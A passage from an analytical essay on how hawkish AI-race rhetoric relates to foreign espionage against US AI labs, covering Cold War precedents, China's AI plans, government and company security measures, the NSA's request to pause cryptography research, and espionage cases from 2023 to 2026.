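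The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, replied in *Pravda* within days, accusing the United States of trying to disarm his country. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) reconstructs the slower practical response from official Soviet documents, including the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had worked on arms policy for the Communist Party's Central Committee. In 1985 the leadership approved a large package of research on missile defence and space weapons. Much of it consisted of projects the Soviet arms industry already wanted, and SDI gave their sponsors a new argument. Podvig found that Soviet planners soon settled on cheaper countermeasures, chiefly better missiles and anti-satellite weapons.

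Some evidence also points to heavier intelligence work. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2009) reports that Kataev recalled a large share of the intelligence cables reaching his office in the mid-1980s being about missile defence. Kataev wondered whether the Americans were deliberately flooding Moscow with the subject.

The timing makes it hard to attribute Soviet attention to the speech itself. By 1985 SDI had its own Pentagon office, contractors and a budget of more than a billion dollars a year, which would have given Soviet officers good reason to watch it even if they had ignored the speech.

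Soviet collectors were also interested in American missile defence before Reagan's speech. The Pentagon's 1985 account lists their request for research on it, and that request very probably predates the speech, because the account's inside information dates mostly from the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Soviet Union had its own missile defences around Moscow and had worked on laser weapons for years, and its engineers would have wanted American results in any case. Soviet fear of an American attack also predated the speech, since the KGB and the GRU had begun a worldwide search for signs of a surprise nuclear strike in 1981.

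Soviet opinion was divided on whether the shield would work. A group of scientists around the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov argued that an attacker could overwhelm or evade it for much less than the shield would cost to build. Mikhail Gorbachev still took it seriously enough to make limits on SDI a condition of the deep arms cuts he discussed with Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, and the talks collapsed over that condition. A few months later Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, publicly dismissed the shield as a "Maginot line in space". Soon afterwards Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles without waiting for a deal on SDI.

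A government can therefore respond to a claim that its own experts doubt. Gorbachev could worry about what the research might produce, or about what Washington might do if it came to believe in a perfect missile shield, without believing in one himself.

The Pentagon also tried to take advantage of Soviet uncertainty. Officials planned to set off an explosion if an interceptor passed near its target in an early test, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. The first interceptors missed by too much for this to be worth trying, and officials dropped the plan before a test succeeded in June 1984. Exaggerated claims about a technology can mislead a rival even when nobody plans to deceive it, and the rival may then spend time and agents on something that turns out not to work.

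SDI had a more lasting effect in China. In March 1986 four senior Chinese scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping that the country had to keep up with foreign high technology, citing SDI and a European research programme called Eureka. Deng approved the idea within days. The resulting 863 Programme, named after the year and month of the letter, funded research in fields including space, lasers and intelligent computers. In a 2011 report to Congress, the US counterintelligence office alleged that the programme also supported the secret acquisition of American technology.

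Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing a path from an American speech to theft. But the path runs through a real research programme and a second foreign one, and the letter and the accusation are a quarter of a century apart. China was also trying to modernize its science regardless of the speech. The speech may have helped the four scientists win their argument and so added to Chinese demand for technology in general.

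### Where China's 2017 AI plan came from

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its core AI industry was to be worth more than a trillion yuan by 2030, or about $150 billion at the 2017 exchange rate.

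Many accounts trace China's 2017 AI plan to the Go victories of AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, which originated in China and which many experts had expected people to dominate for years longer. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Paul Mozur of The New York Times reported that summer that two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI compared the Lee match to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which had shocked Americans into spending more on science.

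American policy documents were also read in Beijing. The Obama administration published two reports on AI in October 2016 and another in December. They drew little attention in the United States after Donald Trump won the election, but Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania argued in Foreign Policy in September 2017 that China's plan closely followed the reports' recommendations. The October reports dealt mainly with research funding, regulation, skills and safety, and neither was hawkish.

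The Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, announced in November 2014, was closer to a securitizing move. It aimed to keep the American military ahead of China and Russia through new technology, with a large role for AI and autonomous machines. Kania (2017) showed in *Battlefield Singularity* that Chinese military writers studied the strategy closely and drew on it in their thinking about AI.

China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and said that the major developed countries were treating it as a way to strengthen their economies and protect national security.

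But China was already moving in this direction. The 863 Programme had paid for research on intelligent computers since the 1980s. In May 2015 the government published *Made in China 2025*, an industrial policy that gave intelligent manufacturing a central place. Two months later the State Council's "Internet Plus" guidelines listed AI among 11 areas for development. The guidelines came eight months before AlphaGo played Lee and more than a year before the White House reports, so neither can have put AI on China's agenda. The Pentagon strategy did come earlier, but the guidelines were about industry and services, not war.

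Foreign events seem to have affected how high AI ranked among China's priorities and how quickly officials acted. Before 2016, AI was one promising technology in a list. By the summer of 2017, it had its own national plan, with dates and sums attached. It is hard to tell how much each influence mattered, because the AlphaGo matches, the American reports, rapid progress in machine learning and the growth of Chinese internet companies all came within about two years of one another, and an adviser who wanted a national plan could have cited any of them.

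No public evidence links the 2017 plan to an order for secret intelligence collection. A government can make a technology a high economic priority and rely on training, investment and recruitment to get it. But China's leadership used the plan to tell every ministry and province that it wanted AI, more than seven years before the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI.

The 2017 plan limits what the American rhetoric of 2024 could have added. An official in Beijing didn't need Aschenbrenner or Altman to learn that AI mattered to national power, because the State Council had already said so. On that question, China resembles the rival that was already convinced and changes its mind very little. Chinese readers could still have learned something from the later rhetoric about three narrower questions that the plan didn't settle: whether AGI might arrive within a few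 years, whether a handful of American companies held the decisive technology, and whether Washington meant to use it to dominate others.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In all three cases, demonstrations and spending seem to have influenced governments more than statements did. Stalin knew about the American bomb project for years but gave the Soviet one top priority only after Hiroshima. AlphaGo's victories impressed Chinese officials more than a policy paper could have. Soviet interest in SDI grew as the programme received funding. Public statements still had some influence, mostly by helping people who already wanted a project argue for it, as Flyorov, the Soviet arms designers and Deng's four correspondents did.

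None of the three cases shows that a speech caused a particular theft, but three cases are too few to rule it out. Historians remember these cases because the technology or the announcement turned out to matter, whereas speeches that rivals ignored leave little trace. Any direct order would also most likely be in the archives that remain closed.

Writers on AI policy often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and she defends the practice. Critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful, for instance when it shows that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

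Her argument applies well to espionage, where the differences between nuclear weapons and AI change the likely effect of rhetoric. Soviet scientists could not buy an atomic bomb and test it, so Stalin had to rely on stolen papers, American statements and finally the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Published tests and ordinary users supply much of the evidence about what an AI model can do, and each new release adds to it, which leaves less for rhetoric to add.

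A thief may also gain more from an AI lab than the nuclear cases suggest. Fuchs gave Moscow a design, but the Soviet Union still needed four years, scarce uranium and a vast workforce to build the bomb. Model weights are a finished product, so even a small increase in a rival's spying could do more damage than a similar increase did in the 1940s. Stolen training methods are more like Fuchs's design, because the rival would still have to train a model.

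AI secrets may be no easier to keep. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from the Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project that important AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. Commercial labs find secrecy harder in some ways, because they must serve customers and compete for staff who can leave for a rival.

Commercial secrecy does make a halt in publication less revealing. Flyorov could infer a weapons project from missing papers because physicists in 1940 had hardly any other reason to stop publishing. AI companies have for years kept methods secret to protect their profits, so a foreign analyst who notices that a lab has stopped writing about some technique can't easily tell whether it has military value or just saves money.

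## How security framing brings protection to AI labs

The US Army guarded the secrets of the Manhattan Project, but AI labs mostly pay for their own security. People who warn about foreign theft argue that companies will never buy enough security, and that the government will step in only if it sees a threat to the nation.

### Why labs would spend too little

If a foreign government steals a lab's model weights, the lab may lose some customers, but the rest of the country could lose much more, including a military advantage. Suppose better security would cost a lab $200 million and prevent a theft that would cost the lab $100 million and everyone else $1 billion. The spending would benefit the country as a whole, but the lab would lose money on it.

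Competition also discourages labs from improving their security. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for security may fall behind its competitors, although the country would be better off if every lab accepted it. He thought progress at 90% of full speed was clearly better than full speed with everything instantly stolen.

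That comparison is easy because he assumed thieves take everything. If theft currently destroys 30% of the value of a lab's lead, security measures that slow the lab by 10% are worthwhile only if they cut that loss to below about 22%.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, found signs of the same incentives inside the industry. They wrote the report for their company, Gladstone AI, after interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers. A former OpenAI researcher, who stressed that he was guessing, told them that the company's leaders understood the danger of Chinese spying but expected the government to do little about poor security, and expected to lose their power if they fell behind in the race.

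Some of the neglect probably comes from ignorance of what an attacker could do. Former special forces operators who inspected an AI data centre for the Gladstone report found a way to disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months on a budget of $20,000 to $30,000. A fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. The owner would bear much of the loss from an attack and so had good reason to pay for the fix, which makes ignorance a likelier explanation than the gap between private and public losses.

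Companies can keep secrets when their profits depend on it. Aschenbrenner pointed to trading firms that protect strategies an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. He thought labs could reach a similar standard on their own, and that this would probably protect them from ordinary commercial espionage. But he didn't think it would stop a government that had made the labs its top priority.

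Labs would need help they can't buy to protect themselves against such a government. Intelligence agencies know how foreign services operate and can warn a lab that one of them is interested in it. A lab's own government can also vet employees more deeply than an employer can, and threaten leakers with prison. Harris and Harris also wanted the government to pay for security directly, because investors have little reason to. They wanted it to let labs hire and dismiss people based on background checks without fear of lawsuits. Aschenbrenner cited an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal AGI weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project.

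Harris and Harris argued that a lab in a race can't protect its weights from theft unless it also protects its data centres from destruction. If an attacker destroys the most secure data centre, the lab must either stop work or move the weights to a less secure site. Defending buildings against military attack is usually a government's job.

The warning also has to come early. Secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months, so a government that waits for proof of a disastrous theft will start building too late.

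In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, published in War on the Rocks in August 2025, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold proposed leaving low-risk models unregulated and putting the most dangerous ones in government-audited data centres, with federal clearances for staff and a new classification system for the models. He expected resistance from a Congress and White House that disliked regulation. But he thought a national security framing might win over enough defence-minded lawmakers, since they could see the spending as a joint investment with the labs rather than a burden on them.

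This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on a precise date for AGI. But Aschenbrenner's version makes the awkward assumption that American labs will respond to his warning faster than Beijing does. He called it a "saving grace" that China's leaders probably weren't yet convinced that AGI was coming, so labs only had to stay ahead of a Chinese effort that was still growing. Yet he wrote this in a public essay that said AI secrets would determine the outcome of a third world war.

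### Are the labs already penetrated?

Harris and Harris claimed that all the leading American labs "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. If they were right, China had little left to learn from American speeches about what the labs held, and advocates hardly needed rhetoric to argue for better security.

The claim rests mainly on the judgement of one former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence. Some people inside the labs had also told Harris and Harris, for an earlier investigation, that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher said colleagues joked that they worked at "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything they did. A former senior intelligence official said that unpublished Google research had reached students at Chinese universities.

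Other evidence shows that theft was possible. A former OpenAI researcher described one flaw that could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights off its servers unnoticed. The researcher said staff reported both flaws and managers left them open for months. Harris and Harris added public cases, including a Google engineer's theft of AI secrets.

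None of this identifies a case in which a particular state stole a particular lab's frontier weights. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how much the insiders had seen and how much they suspected. Weak security shows only that theft was possible. A careful thief would leave no trace, though, so the lack of a public case doesn't show that the labs are safe.

Repetition makes the claim look better supported than it is. In 2024 Aschenbrenner quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who compared lab security to Swiss cheese and said his "own assumption" was that China was getting nightly downloads of American AI research and code. Arnold's article repeated the Swiss cheese comparison next to a summary of the Gladstone report.

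There is also some evidence against the most dramatic version of the claim. In April 2026 the White House accused groups, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models. They would have little reason to go to that trouble if they already had the models' weights. This isn't conclusive, because China's spies might keep stolen weights from Chinese companies, but it makes it less likely that Chinese developers routinely get stolen weights to use.

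"Penetrated" can mean anything from one employee passing on gossip to a complete copy of the newest model being stolen. The labs have thousands of staff between them, and a capable intelligence service is trying to recruit them, so the first kind of penetration is likely. Harris and Harris recommended assuming that China knows every training secret the labs have. That assumption is sensible for designing defences, but it isn't a finding about what China has.

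### What the government delivered

American officials were warning the labs before the 2024 essays appeared. Defense One's *The NSA Is Warning AI Startups* (2023) reports that General Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told Congress in April 2023 that his agency had urged American companies to secure their AI because adversaries would target it. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones, set up an AI Security Center that September.

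President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, went further than any earlier order by making it government policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence threats. It gave officials 90 days to review whether the country's intelligence priorities did enough to identify those threats. The director of national intelligence had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The White House said the memorandum made spying on rivals' operations against the American AI industry a top-tier priority, and that agencies would give developers timely counterintelligence information.

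The memorandum came four months after *Situational Awareness*, but Biden had already commissioned it in his executive order of October 2023. That order treated AI mainly as a source of risks to regulate, so the process that produced the clearest counterintelligence instructions of the period began with risk framing.

Those instructions lasted less than two years. President Trump signed a replacement, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026, and rescinded Biden's memorandum. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) described the change within three weeks, which suggests analysts in Shanghai follow such documents closely. The new memorandum still directs agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). It isn't public whether foreign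 operations against the industry kept their top-tier rank.

Only a few of the more than 90 actions proposed in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 concerned the security of labs. One was for the defence, homeland security and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies to work with leading developers against hackers, insiders and other threats. Another was to set up a centre for sharing information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure. A third was to create technical standards for high-security AI data centres intended for military and intelligence work. The plan placed no requirements on labs and provided no money for their security.

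In July 2026 H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to Trump, told the House Intelligence Committee that American counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" the threat because the long campaign against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, said at the same hearing that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. The hearing was part of a review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, 25 years after the attacks, according to the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026).

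These witnesses no longer held office and may not have known about current secret programmes. But Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) also described a gap that doesn't depend on their judgement. The White House had given the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific duties to protect quantum computing research from foreign spies, but had set up no equivalent framework for AI. Quantum computing has attracted much less talk of survival and dominance than AI, so more of this talk doesn't reliably mean more protection.

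David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the same committee what was missing. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he asked for lasting channels through which agencies could give labs classified warnings, help them vet staff and coordinate with them after a break-in. In return, labs would have to meet serious standards for access, monitoring and suppliers' security. Biden's memorandum had promised at least the classified warnings almost two years earlier. In November 2026 the chairmen's joint report for the House Homeland Security Committee still recommended that the government share threat information.

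The delay is partly due to staff shortages at the agencies that would do the work. Lohn told the US-China commission in April 2026 that layoffs, uncertain leadership and repeated shutdowns had weakened the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. He suggested that Congress set specific security rules for the largest developers, since the state laws in California and New York are vague. If Congress didn't act, CISA might be able to issue binding directives, as the Transportation Security Administration did for pipelines and railways. He also wanted Congress to demand proof that labs could protect their technology before giving them public money or relief from regulation.

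That last proposal would fix the main weakness in the commission's call for a Manhattan Project, which offered companies contracts without asking for security in return. It would also make mobilization much easier to measure, because a lab would have to show what it had done.

In its clearest public statement on the subject, on 8 December 2026, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the companies to defend against them. The agency issued the statement to deny that it was slowing AI research (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement confirms that the NSA now helps the labs, but the agency didn't say how often it shares classified warnings, or whether any lab has become harder to steal from.

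### What the companies did, and why

The labs have also taken many security measures themselves. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November, which reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and separated parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta's superintelligence team had a building that other employees couldn't enter, and even senior vice-presidents needed approval to visit.

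OpenAI had also made Aristedes Mahairas, a former FBI official, its head of corporate security in August 2025, and Nakasone had joined its board. Anthropic had set up a national security advisory council whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that people were applying for jobs under false identities and that foreign states or competitors could pressure employees after they were hired.

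About 40 people from across the industry have been working on defences against the most capable states. One of the group's leaders said in a talk, *Security*, that the group aimed to give American labs the option of reaching RAND's highest security level within three years.

Most of these measures have plausible causes other than the alarm that began in 2024. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, so the last column of the table is a matter of judgement.

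| Measure | Other likely causes | Contribution of hawkish framing |
|---|---|---|
| NSA warnings to companies, 2023 | China's long record of stealing technology | None from the 2024 texts, which came later |
| Biden's counterintelligence orders, October 2024 | The executive order of 2023 | Probably small |
| Trump's order to guard models, June 2026 | The military's growing reliance on the models | Probably large |
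| Restricted offices | Leaks to competitors and the press | Probably small |
| Insider-risk teams and checks on applicants | Spy cases, fake applicants and demands from large customers | Small to moderate |
| Work on the highest security level | RAND's 2024 report and concern about AI safety | Probably large |

Ordinary business reasons explain more of the companies' behaviour than their talk of national importance suggests. A bank that gives a lab confidential data will ask how the lab protects it. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose serious risks, regardless of its leaders' views on China. OpenAI announced Nakasone's appointment in June 2024, days after Aschenbrenner published his essay, so the essay almost certainly didn't prompt it.

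Security framing matters more for measures that bring no commercial return. No ordinary customer would pay a lab to keep its weights on an isolated network that could withstand years of work by a foreign intelligence service. To justify the expense, someone has to believe that a foreign state might make such an effort and that the whole country would suffer if it succeeded. Labs have also made the least progress on these measures.

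### What protection costs

Most proposals for strict security start with lab staff, many of whom come from abroad. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading labs were born outside the United States and that many were Chinese nationals. Former officials described how Chinese intelligence pressures people with family in China. It might begin by limiting a relative's health care or career, then seize property or imprison someone. The officials said it also targets American citizens of Chinese origin.

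Harris and Harris concluded that a government project would need detailed questions about family and travel, constant monitoring, and reviews of personal phones and laptops. They acknowledged a direct trade-off between security and talent, and praised Chinese researchers' contributions. They suggested expanding an existing programme that gives foreign scientists limited access to the US national laboratories.

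Even when a foreign intelligence service regularly pressures members of a group, most of them are not spies. Screening that treats ancestry as a warning sign will subject many loyal people to investigation and may miss a disloyal person with no family abroad. It can also drive the expertise it is meant to protect to a rival country. Qian Xuesen, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties and left for China in 1955. He went on to lead China's missile programme.

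An AI researcher who leaves because of such suspicion takes along years of unwritten knowledge, which China then doesn't have to steal. To weaken Chinese recruitment, Lohn therefore recommended easier visas and a more welcoming climate for foreign researchers. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at a June 2026 hearing on Chinese espionage also cautioned against broad measures aimed at China.

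Governments can use national security to justify either welcoming foreign AI workers or treating them with suspicion. Biden's memorandum treated bringing skilled AI workers to the United States as a national security priority, but that policy ended with the rest of the memorandum.

Another drawback of describing AI as a race is that it makes any delay look dangerous, including delays caused by strict security. Harris and Harris themselves wrote that falling behind China is just as bad whether the cause is theft or burdensome security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets Trump's June memorandum as a shift from careful governance to fast adoption. The memorandum includes protection for models, but an official with a deadline for using them may not wait until they are secure.

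*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop a state would slow research into making AI safe, as well as commercial progress. Someone who wants tight security because advanced AI is dangerous would therefore have to accept slower work on other dangers it poses, at least for a while.

Protection also gives the government more control over the companies. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* describes how Trump's memorandum offers closer cooperation to companies that accept the Pentagon's demands. The memorandum also directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the administration's policy, according to the legal news service Mondaq. A lab that depends on the government for warnings about spies might hesitate to refuse an unrelated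 request.

Some of this control is hidden from the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people know and sometimes slows them down. VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He approved of the government's approach to encryption, but Congress and the courts can't easily correct secret control if officials misuse it.

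### The dispute over cryptography

Protecting AI labs can lead the government to ask them to stop work, as a dispute about encryption showed in late 2026. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken it but thought they might with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the research and use it to break encryption.

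The New York Times reported the request on 3 December. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted the two companies to pause their research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that the public was in no immediate danger. They had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

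On 8 December the NSA denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, described this as a response to reports of the request, but the sentences Lotz quoted do not mention a request. The agency could have asked for a pause in one narrow field and still believed that it wasn't slowing AI. It is also unclear whether all the companies stopped.

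A pause can be good protection, because nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist. A pause is easier to justify for code-breaking than for most AI research, since a stolen method might let a foreign service read a great deal of private communication. But the companies had to take advice from the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them and would benefit if the best new research passed through a team it helped to supervise.

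Hawkish framing had little to do with the request. The labs' results alarmed the agency, and officials who simply wanted to win the race would have asked for faster work. The episode does show that the government can act quickly on evidence of a specific danger, without a Manhattan Project or a new law.

### When protection reveals a weak point

Extra protection can also reveal weaknesses to the people it is meant to stop. The political scientist Robert Powell analysed this problem in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007). In his model, a defender has several sites to protect and knows more than the attacker about how vulnerable they are. The attacker sees how the defender divides its resources and then chooses a target. Spending more on a weak site makes an attack there less likely to succeed, but the attacker may also infer from the spending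 that the site is weak.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A lab keeps copies of the same weights in its own data centre and in a contractor's. Everyone knows that an attack on the lab's own centre would succeed 50% of the time. An attack on the contractor's centre would succeed 30% of the time, or 70% if the centre has a serious flaw, and there is a 25% chance that it does. An attacker who can't tell whether the flaw exists will expect a 40% chance of success there, and so will attack the lab's own centre.

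Suppose the lab discovers that the contractor does have the flaw. It sends the contractor extra guards and equipment, which lower the chance of a successful attack there from 70% to 60%. If the attacker notices and guesses the reason, it will switch to the contractor, and the lab's risk will rise from 50% to 60% because of its own precautions.

| What the attacker knows | What the lab does | Site attacked | Chance of theft |
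|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the flaw | Nothing | Lab's own centre | 50% |
| Infers the flaw from the upgrade | Visible upgrade worth 10 points | Contractor | 60% |
| Infers the flaw from the upgrade | Visible upgrade worth 30 points | Lab's own centre | 50% |
| Already knows of the flaw | Nothing | Contractor | 70% |
| Already knows of the flaw | Visible upgrade worth 10 points | Contractor | 60% |

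Visible protection backfires here only if the attacker didn't know about the flaw and the repair is too small. Powell found that secrecy generally matters more than repairing weak sites when those sites are no easier to improve than others. In that case, the defender does best to divide its resources the same way whether or not it has found a hidden flaw. If weak sites are much easier to improve, repairing them can be worthwhile even though it gives away information.

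Powell's problem concerns hidden vulnerabilities, so it has little bearing on the risk of drawing attention to labs that are already famous. Foreign intelligence services already know that OpenAI and Anthropic matter. A general announcement that the government will help protect them reveals almost nothing about where to attack, so the fear of drawing attention is a poor reason to leave them undefended.

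Details of a company's security can help an attacker. A separate building shows visitors where the company keeps its most sensitive work, and a sudden search for specialists in one kind of insider threat may hint at a recent problem. Harris and Harris handled this sensibly in most of their report. They told the public that data centres had serious flaws but blacked out the methods of attack and randomised the length of the blacked-out passages. They were less careful when they named the maker of a widely used server component and called it a soft target, although a capable intelligence service probably knew that already.

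Protection can also reveal that something is valuable, an effect Powell's vulnerability model doesn't cover. The labs' progress on encryption stayed secret for months, but once reporters learned that the NSA had asked for a pause, foreign services had good reason to think the results were worth stealing. They would have learned less if the agency had already required the same precautions for all sensitive mathematical research.

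Small companies face the greatest risk of this kind. Feith wants the government to offer help to start-ups when they cross a "counterintelligence threshold", the point at which their technology becomes strategically important. If officials visibly protect a little-known company, they may reveal its importance to Beijing. Confidential help would reduce that risk. So would rules that apply to every company above a certain size, such as those Lohn proposed for the largest AI developers, because a foreign service learns much less about which company has important secrets when they all have the same security.

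## Espionage against AI companies from 2023 to 2026

If hawkish framing had made AI labs a higher priority for foreign intelligence services, the known spying cases should include some sign of it. Few cases are known, and the accounts of them come from criminal courts, company statements, and unnamed officials talking to reporters. Two of the targets, Nvidia and Palantir, are not AI labs. No one has publicly shown that a state service copied a leading model's weights in any of these cases.

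### Cases with roots before the 2024 essays

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. Executives told employees about the break-in in April 2023 but did not tell the public, and it was not reported until July 2024. They did not notify law enforcement because they thought the hacker had no ties to a government, according to Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*.

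The executives' belief is the only public evidence about who was responsible. They may have been right, but a company is less likely to find out if it doesn't call in investigators. After the break-in, Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI's board that its security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, and in June 2024 he made the same argument publicly in *Situational Awareness*. The break-in probably contributed to this securitizing move, whereas critics of such rhetoric fear that it will lead to intrusions.

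Linwei Ding's thefts from Google also began before the 2024 essays, so the essays could not have caused them. Ding was a software engineer who copied files about the chips, data centres and software that Google uses to train AI models. Prosecutors alleged that a Chinese technology company had paid him $14,800 a month since June 2022, plus a bonus and stock, without his managers' knowledge. In November 2023 he went to an investor conference in Beijing to raise money for his own start-up. He told investors that he had experience with Google's computing platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to WRAL's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing AI Secrets for Chinese Firm*.

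The authorities arrested Ding in March 2024, three months before Aschenbrenner published his essay. The first indictment charged him with four counts of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors later added charges, and Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026) reports that a San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

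The offence of economic espionage covers anyone who steals a trade secret intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, its agent or a body it controls. Prosecutors don't have to prove that an official requested the theft. Reuters reported that Ding stole to benefit two Chinese companies he secretly worked for. FDD, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) that he stole "on behalf of the Chinese government". That wording suggests an intelligence operation, which the verdict alone does not establish.

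Ding wanted a second salary and his own company. Prosecutors also alleged in a revised 2025 indictment that he had shown his employees a presentation citing Chinese national policies that encouraged a domestic AI industry. If any government's rhetoric encouraged these thefts, it was probably the Chinese government's.

The 2024 attempt to phish OpenAI's staff, or trick them into opening a harmful file or giving up a password, is harder to classify. Fiegerman (2024) reported in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* that a group posed as a ChatGPT user and sent customer-support emails to employees. The attempt failed. The group had also been using ChatGPT to research software vulnerabilities and write code.

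The Washington Times (2024) reported that another organization's security team saw the group sending the emails and alerted OpenAI. In *SweetSpecter* (2024), named after researchers' label for the group, OpenAI called it a "suspected China-based adversary", based on "a credible source" it did not identify. The group also phished governments around the world, which suggests it had an intelligence customer, though a contractor could have chosen the same targets hoping to sell what it found. Researchers had been tracking the group since 2023, so it existed before the essays, but it may have started targeting OpenAI either before or after they appeared.

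### The cases of autumn 2026

Five more reports came out within about two months in autumn 2026. On 1 October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials*, described phishing campaigns that the security company Proofpoint had identified. The hackers approached American AI policy researchers while posing as former American officials and an Anthropic employee, then tried to get into the researchers' cloud accounts. They did not attack Anthropic itself.

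Of all the cases, this one best fits a signalling effect. Policy researchers don't have model weights, but some know what officials in Washington are planning. A rival that had read about an American bid for dominance and wanted to know whether it was serious would be interested in their email. However, Chinese hackers have targeted American policy experts on many subjects for many years, and may have turned to AI specialists simply because AI had become a larger part of foreign policy.

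On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. Nine days later, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications. Investigators said security footage showed him near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

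Alfozan is a Saudi citizen, and much of the later argument in court was about the Saudi government. Prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom, but they did not charge him with spying. They wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

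Prosecutors also alleged that the Saudi government had booked one-way flights to Riyadh for him and his family, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail. These facts are suggestive, but a government can also help a citizen it didn't send to spy. On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

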